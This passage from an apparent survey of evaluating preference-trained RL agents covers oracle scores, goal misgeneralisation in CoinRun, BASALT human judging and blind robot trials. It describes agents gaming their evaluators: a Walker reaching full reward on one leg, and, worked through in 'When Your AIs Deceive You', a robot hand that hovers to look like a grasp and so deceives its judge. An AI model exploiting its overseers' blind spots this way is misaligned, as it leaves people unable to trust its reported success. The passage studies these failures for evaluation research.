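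There are still theoretical reasons for some caution about unfamiliar behaviour. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) analyses one-step decisions learned from recorded data. If an agent takes the action with the highest learned reward, the guarantee on its performance depends on how well the data cover all the policies it might choose. If it penalises actions with little supporting data, the data only need to cover the best policy. The paper notes that this pessimistic approach is harder to implement.

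*PAWS* tries to reduce the gap between the data that train the reward and the data that train the policy. Most methods fit the reward to totals over clips, then use it to judge single steps. *PAWS* instead learns how good each action is compared with the alternatives, then updates the policy on whole clips, weighted by their total scores. Both stages therefore use the network on clips of the same length, but this adds no information about behaviour missing from the recordings.

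Other remedies collect feedback that separates the real reason for a choice from features that only happen to accompany it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds short explanations, such as "avoids collisions", to comparisons. Its method, ReCouPLe, trains the reward network to score behaviour on features related to the stated reason and to give less weight to the rest. When the misleading correlations changed, its rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of competing methods, and policies for new tasks performed up to twice as well.

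*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets people correct a learned reward by changing the scene. In one test, a robot arm had to learn that a laptop mattered, but the laptop started near a cup. When people only corrected the robot's movements, none of the models learned that the laptop mattered, and all of them gave weight to the area where both objects had started. More corrections in the same scene would still leave it unclear whether the laptop or the area mattered, whereas moving the laptop away from the cup makes the two explanations lead to different predictions.

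## High oracle scores without the intended behaviour

The spinning Reacher arm earned a low oracle return, so anyone who checked it could tell that training had gone wrong. That check works only if the oracle reward measures what the person cares about. If the reward leaves something out, a policy can earn the maximum score with behaviour the person would reject, or score badly while doing what they wanted.

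### A two-legged robot that walks on one leg

When Lee and colleagues trained the Control Suite's Walker on the benchmark's own walking reward in 2021, it reached the maximum score while using only one leg. They then trained the same body with PEBBLE on 200 human comparisons, and it learned to walk on both legs, more like a person.

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses the same task and gives its reward as

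$$r = \frac{3 \cdot \text{standing} + \text{upright}}{4} \cdot \text{move}.$$

The first term depends on the height of the torso, the second on its angle and the third on its forward speed. A Walker whose torso is high, upright and fast enough therefore earns the full reward of 1 at every step, regardless of its gait.

The formula can even give a higher reward to the gait that people like less. Suppose a two-legged walk tilts the torso a little, so that the upright term falls to 0.9 while the other two stay at 1. The reward is then 0.975 per step, or 975 over an episode, against 1,000 for a one-legged walk with a perfectly upright torso. A simulated teacher that never errs would choose the one-legged walk every time, and asking it more questions would only teach the agent that walk more reliably. Lee and colleagues don't report what their two-legged Walker scored, so it's unclear whether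 it lost points this way.

PEBBLE had also matched ordinary reinforcement learning on this task after 1,400 simulated comparisons. This shows that PEBBLE can recover the benchmark's reward, but an agent could have reached the same score using one leg or both.

The evidence for the two gaits is as limited as for PEBBLE's other taught behaviours. Lee and colleagues show five frames of each agent and don't report how many runs ended in each gait. Whether using one leg is a fault also depends on what the person wants, since someone who only needed the torso carried forward would be satisfied. Still, one example is enough to show that an agent can get the maximum score with a gait that the researchers considered reward exploitation.

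### Disagreement over death in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple full of traps. The game awards points for progress and subtracts none for dying, but the contractors who worked for Ibarz and colleagues penalised deaths. The resulting agent was passive. A cautious agent can satisfy such contractors and still score almost nothing.

The contractors presumably wanted the passive agent to explore without dying, but it learned only to avoid dying. Its low score therefore reflects a real failure as well as a difference between what the contractors wanted and what the game rewards. The Enduro car that keeps level with traffic is a clearer example of this difference, because its teachers wanted that behaviour and the game does not reward it.

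Scarce points probably made the disagreement worse. When neither clip contains any points, a simulated teacher declares a tie, but a contractor who sees the explorer die in one clip picks the other. Contractors may therefore have based a large share of their clear preferences on deaths, which would have given the reward network much more information about dying than about treasure.

Careless answers could also explain part of the low score. When simulated teachers made mistakes at the contractors' rate, performance fell sharply in this game, though not in most others. The researchers blame both mistakes and the penalty for dying, but these tests can't show how much each contributed.

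They also don't explain how they distinguished mistakes from sincere disagreements. If they counted every answer that contradicted the game score, some of the "errors" were the contractors' actual preferences.

The pattern of disagreements could help to distinguish random mistakes from a different goal. Random mistakes affect all pairs alike, whereas a dislike of death changes answers only when somebody dies. Suppose contractors contradicted the score in 7% of pairs without a death and in 60% of pairs with a death in one clip. Carelessness could explain the first figure but not the second. Collecting more answers would also help, because random mistakes tend to average out while a different goal becomes clearer.

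### The right reward and the wrong goal

A high score can mislead even when the oracle reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on correct rewards and found that some had learned to pursue a different goal from the intended one. These agents earned full reward in training because both goals led to the same behaviour there. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

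Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

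An agent that runs past a coin sometimes touches it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would touch a coin it couldn't see. The trained agents touched the coin only slightly more often than that. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), puts a standard agent's advantage over its baseline at 3.63% and suggests that even this could come from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

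The researchers also tested what the agents were heading for. They used PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall. The policy had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, and neither had learned about the coin. Someone who inspected only the critic would therefore have misidentified the policy's goal.

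Incompetence can also produce a low score in a new environment, so the definition has to exclude it. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$. Either an agent was pursuing some goal, or a fixed rule was reacting to whatever was in front of it. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\, \eta(R),$$

where $R$ runs over possible goals and $\eta(R)$ is how plausible each goal was beforehand. A similar sum over fixed rules gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The policy has misgeneralised if its reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and aimless paths about 7%. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, where researchers have to judge from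 what the agent does.

### Why the training score cannot reveal it

In the CoinRun training levels, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end always happen together. An agent trying to get the coin would therefore earn the same score as one trying to reach the right-hand end, however many training levels a researcher tested them on.

Including a few training levels in which the intended goal and the wrong goal require different behaviour doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from learning the wrong one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of them and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once a policy is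 within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, it can stop with this policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

Suppose the best return is 1 on every level and $\alpha$ is 1%. The policy with the wrong goal then averages at least 0.99 in training, and few experiments could distinguish 0.99 from 1 given the usual variation between runs. In a new environment where the goals always conflict, the same policy might score 0.

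These agents trained on a written reward, but human comparisons would have the same problem. If the coin is at the right-hand end in every clip, a teacher who wants the agent to get the coin and a teacher who wants it to run right will give the same answers. The learned reward might then be for reaching the wall, and a policy trained on it might learn a third goal. The teacher can't correct either mistake until a clip shows the coin somewhere else.

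### Moving the goal

The simplest test is therefore to move the goal and see where the agent goes. Moving the goal during training can also help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in the level.

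Some tasks need more variation than others. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in one corner. The mouse still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on sets of levels in which between 0.001% and 10% separated the two goals, then tested them only on levels that did. With ordinary training, a mouse that usually found cheese in a corner kept favouring the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% of levels with the cheese away from the dish was enough. In one analysis, they kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved the cheese to 122 positions to see where a trained agent could still find it.

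They also tested training methods that look for revealing levels automatically. An algorithm estimates the agent's regret on each level, which is the best achievable return minus the agent's own, and trains the agent on levels where regret is high. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. In the corner maze, all versions of this method produced the right goal when only 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest version worked in all three test environments at every share of such levels above zero, but it needed a program to calculate the best possible return for each level. In a more complex game with keys and chests, a version that had to estimate this return did worse than ordinary training.

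These methods use an oracle reward to find out what an agent is pursuing, so they assume that the reward is correct on the unusual levels too. This can work, as in CoinRun, where the original reward of 10 for the coin exposes the failure as soon as the coin moves. But the one-legged Walker's reward does not depend on how it uses its legs in any environment, so testing the agent elsewhere would not expose the failure.

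### Changed environments in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests have applied the same idea to standard benchmarks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory. Most of their changes make a game easier, for example by stopping all the cars on a road that a chicken has to cross. If an agent does worse on an easier game, greater difficulty can't be the reason.

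In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, and agents learn to work out where the ball is from that paddle's position. Changing the game revealed this shortcut, because the agents play worse when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently. Maps of the parts of the screen that influence an agent would not have revealed it. They highlight the ball as well as both paddles, so they would have suggested that the agent was watching the ball.

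Across 17 games, all the algorithms that Blüml and colleagues tested did much worse on the altered versions, though one with a more complex network, IMPALA, still averaged above expert human level. They also had 128 people practise one game each and then play the original and an altered version, and the people adapted far better than the agents.

A fall in score doesn't prove that an agent has the wrong goal. The Pong agent still tries to return the ball, but it relies on a cue that has stopped working. The CoinRun result is stronger evidence of a wrong goal because the agent competently went somewhere else whenever it could.

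If a policy is small enough, people can also check it by reading it. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the policy is a decision tree, and reading it showed that the agent had learned a route to one fixed goal position. Tests with the goal in random places then confirmed this. Most policies in preference-based learning are neural networks, which nobody can read this way.

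Robot arms have shown similar failures. Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and usually learn from demonstrations. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested three of them on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Their success rates were above 90% on the standard tasks but fell sharply when objects were in different positions or the task changed slightly. On one set of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two models never did. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to conditions such as the camera angle or the robot's starting pose, and that models often ignored the instruction completely.

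Newer results are better on average. According to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 succeeds in 84.6% of the LIBERO-Plus tests, which cover seven kinds of change. But an average over changes in lighting, wording and camera noise can be high even when a model fails on the one change that distinguishes between two goals.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a failure by swapping the requested object with another and recording where the gripper first closed. Five of six models almost always reached for the place where the object had been in training, even though a different object was now there. π0.5 also usually went to the old place, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

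In a second test, the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object. Three of the models still went to the place required by the original task. The other three, including π0.5, usually went to where the newly requested object had been during training. The standard tasks could not reveal that the two groups had learned different shortcuts.

Zhang and colleagues then blocked parts of π0.5 to find the cause. The instruction can influence the arm directly or through the model's processing of the image. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So the model could locate the object, but the direct route often overrode that information. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the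 direct route blocked, so the standard benchmark showed almost nothing of that route's effect. A correction based on this finding raised the success rate with swapped objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training.

### Can a researcher predict the wrong goal?

Researchers could choose a revealing test more easily if they knew which wrong goals to expect. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on a second. The researchers then offered each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

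The choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, much like a chess rating, correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held out from fitting. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. General rules about which feature an agent will follow therefore seem unreliable across environments.

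Brown and Young also found that agents often kept goals from the first stage of training through the second, even when those goals no longer earned any reward. This could matter for preference-based training, in which the learned reward changes many times. If a teacher first rewards leaning back and later rewards a full backflip, the robot might keep a tendency to lean. Nobody has shown this for human comparisons, and each stage of the maze experiments lasted 3 million steps, much longer than the usual interval between updates of a learned reward.

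### What an oracle score is good for

The score and the person's intention can agree or disagree in four ways:

| | The agent does what the person wanted | The agent does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **High oracle score** | An agent trained with varied coin positions collects coins anywhere in a CoinRun level | Walker walks on one leg |
| **Low oracle score** | A car in Enduro keeps level with traffic | The Reacher arm spins and misses its target |

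A researcher who has only an agent's score can work out its row in the table, but not its column. The Enduro car's row is inferred from the game's rules, because the 2017 paper gives no score for that agent. The original CoinRun agent belongs in the top-left cell on its training levels and in the bottom-right cell once the coin moves.

Researchers still have good reasons to use oracle scores. The tests are fast and cheap, and they are easy to repeat and compare because different laboratories can use exactly the same teacher and test different methods on the same questions.

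Another argument is that a method that can't recover a known reward is unlikely to recover an unknown one. A simulated teacher is about the easiest to learn from, because fatigue and changes of mind don't affect its answers and a short formula can express the goal. PEBBLE is consistent with this argument, since it first matched the benchmark's reward and was then used to teach Walker a gait that the reward didn't specify.

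A poor oracle score is a good reason to doubt a method, but not a conclusive one. Human teachers got better results than simulated ones in Ant and Enduro, and at least one published algorithm worked well with human answers but much worse with simulated ones.

A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a method may recover a reward about torso height and speed and still fail to learn what people mean by a natural walk. This reasoning is also about methods, whereas someone who has just trained a robot wants to know about one policy. A high oracle score is good evidence about that policy only if the oracle covers what the person cares about and the tests include situations where a policy pursuing a likely wrong goal would score badly. Both conditions can be met for opening a window, since anyone can see whether it is open and testers can change its location, but they are much harder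 to meet for a style of walking.

Oracle tests could catch more failures with little extra work. Researchers could report scores on altered environments alongside the usual ones and keep some measurements out of training. Counting how often each of Walker's feet touches the ground would have revealed the one-legged walk in every run, without anyone watching a video. But researchers would first have to think of counting footfalls, and the obvious way to discover that this check is needed is to watch videos of Walker.

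## Human judges when no oracle exists

For many tasks, nobody can write even an oracle reward, so people have to watch the agent and judge how well it did. Two MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competitions tested agents this way in the video game Minecraft, in 2021 and 2022. The organisers described each task only in words and paid people to judge the results.

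### Four tasks given in words

In *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) explain why they did not use a standard benchmark. In many Atari games, an agent that receives no reward and only seeks novelty still scores well, because bad play leaves it stuck or dead. With the one-legged Hopper, an agent that gets the same reward at every step reaches about a third of expert performance just by surviving. The Minecraft environment reveals much less about the intended goal, because its players pursue many different goals.

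The four tasks were:

- **FindCave:** find a natural cave within three minutes, without digging down from the surface.
- **MakeWaterfall:** build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then move to a good viewpoint and take a "picture" of it by ending the episode.
- **CreateVillageAnimalPen:** fence in at least two animals of the same kind next to a village house, without harming the village.
- **BuildVillageHouse:** build a house in the style of the village, again without harming it, and give a brief tour.

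Teams could train their agents however they liked, and the organisers supplied human demonstrations. After the deadline, the organisers ran every agent in Minecraft worlds reserved for testing and recorded videos. A judge watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world, then chose the better one or declared a draw. Using the same world made the comparison fair, because even a poor agent can find a cave if it starts next to one.

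### How TrueSkill turns choices into ratings

To rank all the agents from these paired choices, the organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for matching players in online games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, describe a player's skill with two numbers. The mean $\mu$ is the current estimate, and the uncertainty $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that estimate. Performance also varies from match to match, with a standard deviation of $\beta$. Leaving draws aside, the probability that agent 1 beats agent 2 is

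$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is close to the Bradley-Terry model, but with a slightly different curve and with agents in place of clips.

In the standard settings, every newcomer starts with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of $25/3 \approx 8.33$, and $\beta$ is half of that uncertainty, about 4.17. Suppose two agents have means of 30 and 25 and both have an uncertainty of 2. The denominator is $\sqrt{34.7 + 4 + 4} \approx 6.54$, so the first agent wins with probability $\Phi(5/6.54) \approx 0.78$. If both uncertainties were still 8.33, that probability would be only 0.65.

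Each result changes the ratings, and surprising results change them more. The means move to 30.2 and 24.8 if the stronger agent wins, and to 29.2 and 25.8 if the weaker one wins. Either way, both uncertainties shrink slightly. A draw counts as evidence that the two performances were within a set margin of each other, so it pulls the means together.

The BASALT organisers chose which pairs of agents to compare so that each answer would reduce the uncertainty in the agents' ratings as much as possible. They preferred TrueSkill to chess's older Elo system because Elo doesn't estimate that uncertainty. The choice may matter less when only the order of the agents is needed. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, 2026) compared ranking methods on synthetic data and on scores from Atari agents, and found Elo consistently reliable despite its known theoretical flaws. A newer method matched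 Elo on the synthetic data and did better on Atari.

### The results of 2021 and 2022

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers needed thousands of comparisons to get a reasonably stable ranking. The top three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth averaged only 0.05. The organisers say repeating the evaluation might reorder the top three.

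These scores are normalised. For each task, the organisers took each agent's TrueSkill mean, subtracted the average across all agents, and divided by the standard deviation, or by 1 if the standard deviation was below 1. They then averaged each agent's results over the four tasks. A score of 0 therefore means that an agent was average for the group.

The third-placed team, NotYourRL, trained a reward network on comparisons between clips. The network predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted an agent trained by imitation alone. A program had made the comparisons, always preferring expert clips to the agent's, the agent's clips to random ones, and later clips to earlier ones, so the network could have learned to tell an expert from a beginner without learning what makes a good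 waterfall.

The 2022 competition added two human experts and an agent that acted at random. The table shows a selection of the scores reported in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
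| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The best agent, GoUp's, was rated closer to the imitation baseline than to the weaker of the two experts, and it relied partly on scripts. GoUp trained image classifiers and detectors to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, and wrote code for much of the rest. To build a house, the agent ran fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. The rules allowed this, and judges who see only the behaviour have no reason to mark it down. GoUp's rating is therefore evidence of how well its agent performed, but not of how well agents learn from human feedback.

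KAIROS combined imitation with training on human preferences between videos. When judges compared whole attempts, it scored about the same as the imitation baseline, though one entry on a limited budget is weak evidence about the method in general. The organisers awarded the team a research prize for following the competition's intent.

Judges declared draws in 80% of comparisons in 2021 and in 27% to 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved, which would make differences easier to see. But the organisers caution that the fall might be due to their switch from a small pool of contractors to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The newly added human and random players probably also reduced the number of draws, because their videos are easy to tell apart from the rest.

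### What the judging cost, and what else the judges answered

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) released the 2022 judgements as a dataset of 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges. The work took 273 hours and cost 14,849 dollars, or about 4.90 dollars per usable answer. That came to 870 dollars per agent, compared with the 100 dollars per submission estimated in the 2021 proposal. A typical comparison took about five minutes, 60 to 100 times as long as the contractors of 2017 spent on a pair of short clips. At that pace, the 5,500 comparisons used to train one Atari agent would take 458 hours, so judging whole attempts is practical for a final test but hardly for training.

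Some of the cost went on quality control. Judges needed a good record on Mechanical Turk and had to pass a quiz about Minecraft. They had to justify each choice in at least 100 characters, and the organisers removed 417 duplicate, irrelevant or otherwise poor answers.

Judges chose the better player and also answered questions about particular aspects of each task. For MakeWaterfall, they said whether each player had created a waterfall and had ended the video looking at it. They also compared the players' efficiency, choice of location and pictures, and said which seemed more human-like.

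These answers show differences that are lost in the overall rating. GoUp's agent created waterfalls almost as often as the human experts, so it would have scored nearly as well as them on a yes-or-no check for a waterfall. But it did much worse on everything else, including the location and the picture. In FindCave, the same agent searched sensible places but had trouble finding caves, which suggests that its cave detector was the weak point.

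The random agent helps check the judges' answers. It should do badly on every question except the one about harming the village, since it achieves nothing and so does little damage. If judges had rated its houses highly, the researchers would have known something was wrong with the answers.

### Better than the others, or good enough?

A rating depends on the agents in the comparison. If every agent fails to make a waterfall, judges will still prefer the one that at least climbs the mountain, and it will get the highest rating. The ratings would look the same if every agent made a waterfall and the winner's was the prettiest. A draw could likewise mean that both agents succeeded or that both failed.

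For the same reason, nobody can compare GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 with the 0.67 that won in 2021. Even unnormalised ratings don't show whether an agent completed its tasks. *GROOT* (2023) reports TrueSkill means of 34.2 for human players and 29.1 for its best Minecraft agent, with uncertainties of about 1. Under TrueSkill's standard settings, the human would win about 80% of comparisons. The agent might have won the other 20% by completing its tasks, or by failing less badly than the human.

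Recent work on BASALT shows the value of an absolute criterion such as success rate. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Mirror, which generates a video of how to do the task and learns by practice which actions reproduce it. The video model had learned from human demonstrations, but the agent received no rewards and no recordings of the experts' actions. After five hours of play, it had higher success rates at FindCave and MakeWaterfall than any other method without hand-written rules. As far as Ryu and colleagues know, it is also the first agent to succeed at MakeWaterfall through learned behaviour alone.

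If they are right, many agents on the 2022 leaderboard never completed that task. UniTeam's agent, which imitated human play without scripts, was rated −0.10, well above the random agent's −1.29. Judges could presumably see that it behaved more sensibly, which is useful to know, but it still would not have made a waterfall.

Milani and colleagues reasonably argue for relative ratings, though, because it is hard to score an agent that only partly completes a task and hard to ensure that different judges use the same scale. The direct questions in BEDD avoid part of this problem, since judges can answer "Did this player create a waterfall?" without a scale.

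Evaluators can score policies and state a preference between them after watching the same runs. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues had evaluators at seven universities test robot-arm policies on tasks the evaluators chose. Each evaluator ran two anonymous policies from closely matched starting positions, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100, and then wrote which one they preferred and why. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more swiftly or confidently. The researchers recommend reporting both progress scores and preferences.

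Evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also scored the other five policies on each task, bringing the total to 4,284 episodes. The ranking from the comparisons matched the ranking from all the episodes more closely than a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks did. Part of that advantage arose because the comparisons and the fuller ranking used the same tasks and evaluators.

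Pairwise judging can also hide failures that leave people nothing to compare. *VibeVideoBench* (2026) tested AI agents that write code to produce videos, and people compared only the videos that the agents delivered. When the researchers counted a missing video as zero in their automatic scores, one system fell from fourth place to seventh and another rose from ninth to sixth. Unreported training runs hide failures in the same way.

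### When the judge can't see what happened

People can answer even a direct question wrongly if the video is misleading. In OpenAI's 2017 post, a simulated hand only seemed to be grasping an object, which could fool people who understood the task and answered carefully. A single camera shows little about depth, so a hand in front of an object looked much like a hand around it until white lines added to the scene made distance easier to judge.

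Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. Let $s$ be what really happened in an episode and $o$ what the judge saw. The judge forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, the probability of each possible explanation of the video, and values the video at its expected return:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s),$$

where $G(s)$ is the real return. Ordinary preference-based training assumes that the judge sees everything. If each episode always looks the same to the judge, unlimited comparisons will teach the agent to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

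Suppose a robot hand earns 1 for holding an object and 0 otherwise. It can try to grasp the object, which works 60% of the time and otherwise visibly fails. Or it can hover in front of the object, which always looks exactly like a successful grasp. When the judge sees what looks like a successful grasp, they think there is an 80% chance that the hand is holding the object.

| Policy | Real average return | Average return in the judge's eyes |
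|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Hover | 0 | 0.8 |

The judge's comparisons therefore train the robot to hover. A more suspicious judge wouldn't fix this. If the 80% fell to 10%, grasping would earn 0.06 and hovering 0.10, so hovering would still score higher. More judges seeing the same view would give the same answers. With the white lines, judges can tell the two pictures apart, so hovering earns 0 and grasping earns 0.6.

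Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The policy looks better than the best policy would because the judge overestimates it more. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which an agent gives up real return to keep the judge from underestimating it. For example, a robot might spend half of every episode holding objects up to the camera instead of sorting them. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy the judge rates highest is not truly the best, it must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly best policy that the judge rates lower. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.

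Could the computer correct for what the judge can't see? It would need to know the judge's beliefs, and even that may not be enough. In the example, it could work out from the comparisons that

$$0.8 \times R_{\text{grasp}} + 0.2 \times R_{\text{hover}} = 0.8.$$

The real rewards, 1 for grasping and 0 for hovering, satisfy this equation. Rewards of 0.75 for grasping and 1 for hovering also satisfy it, but under those the robot should hover. No number of further comparisons from the same camera can distinguish the two pairs of rewards.

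The correction works in other situations. Lang and colleagues tested it with a simulated judge on two small examples in which an agent installs software and the judge sees only a log. In one, the agent could hide error messages. The corrected method found the best policy in three of four tests, compared with none for the usual method, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

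Someone who did not train the robot can judge it without the lowered standards a teacher might have. But if they watch through the teacher's camera, they have the same blind spots, which the robot may have learned to exploit. An independent judge also needs a different view, such as a second camera, or a further test, such as having the robot lift the object.

BASALT has a milder version of the problem. The videos show only what the player sees, so judges miss damage to the village that happens out of view. The house task partly deals with this by requiring the player to give a tour, turning slowly to show all the walls and the roof.

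### Testing robots fairly

When a robot is tested physically, the person running the test can change the result. *RoboChallenge* (2025) describes a tester who found the box positions where a robot was most likely to succeed and kept using them. The researchers call this the "sweet-spot effect". They also report that the success rate for the same task, model and objects can change from 0% to 100% between tests.

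Even a careful tester can't keep everything constant. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then in 0 of 8 from identical starting positions after an unrelated change to the laboratory. A policy with a true success rate of 65% has only about a 1 in 4,400 chance of failing eight times in a row, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the drop. If the researchers had tested one policy before the change and another after it, they could easily have credited the difference to the policies.

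Several studies deal with both problems by hiding which policy is running and mixing the trials. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the operator sets up one starting position and runs every policy from it in random order before moving to the next. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) uses reference photographs to restore each layout for 420 blind trials of five policies. Before scoring, the researchers dropped five layouts that they couldn't reproduce reliably, so the results could not influence the decision. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) splits the policies into groups so that operators can take breaks before fatigue affects their work.

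Blind trials can use absolute criteria too. *Being-H0.7* (2026) fixed a yes-or-no definition of success for each task and ran 20 blind trials per method. *The Gaussian Is Enough* combines a yes-or-no answer with a score for partial progress, much as RoboArena does. Twenty trials leave a lot of uncertainty, since a policy that succeeds in 14 of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 46% to 88%.

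That range covers only one trained policy. In *Mulligan*'s tests on real robots, each policy came from a single training run, and the paper notes that its error bars exclude variation between runs.

When several people judge the same videos, researchers can also measure how often the judges agree. *Video2World* (2026), which tests AI agents that rebuild filmed scenes in a simulator, gave each comparison to three raters and accepted a preference only if the rater had played at least 90% of each video. *GAMEGO* (2026) had six experts play games written by AI agents without knowing which model had made each game, and reports how often pairs of experts gave the same answer.

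An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often judges would agree by chance. Suppose two judges answer at random, but both declare draws 80% of the time, as in BASALT 2021, and split the rest evenly between left and right. They would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 66\%$ of pairs, so 70% agreement would be barely above chance. If draws made up 30% of answers, chance agreement would be about 34%, and 70% would show that the judges were responding to something in the videos.

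Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. If they all watched the hovering hand from the same camera, they might agree every time that it was holding the object. If other judges watched from the side and disagreed, the researchers would know that one group's view was misleading.

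## Vision-language models as judges of success

BASALT's human judges needed about five minutes per comparison, which is too slow for training, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models instead. These models can make the comparisons, serve as the reward function or grade the finished policy. Milani and colleagues proposed automated evaluation for BASALT to complement human judges.

A model can replace the person in four ways:

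- **Similarity:** it measures how well a frame matches a description of the task.
- **Comparison:** it picks the better of two images or clips.
- **Progress:** it estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, for example on a scale from 1 to 5.
- **Success:** it answers whether the robot did the task.

### Teaching poses with one sentence

The similarity method usually relies on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image into a vector $x_{\text{image}}$ and a text into a vector $x_{\text{text}}$, and training makes the two point in similar directions when the text describes the image. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

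$$r = \frac{x_{\text{text}} \cdot x_{\text{image}}}{\lVert x_{\text{text}} \rVert \, \lVert x_{\text{image}} \rVert}.$$

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used this reward to teach a simulated humanoid eight poses. The only instruction for one pose was "a humanoid robot kneeling".

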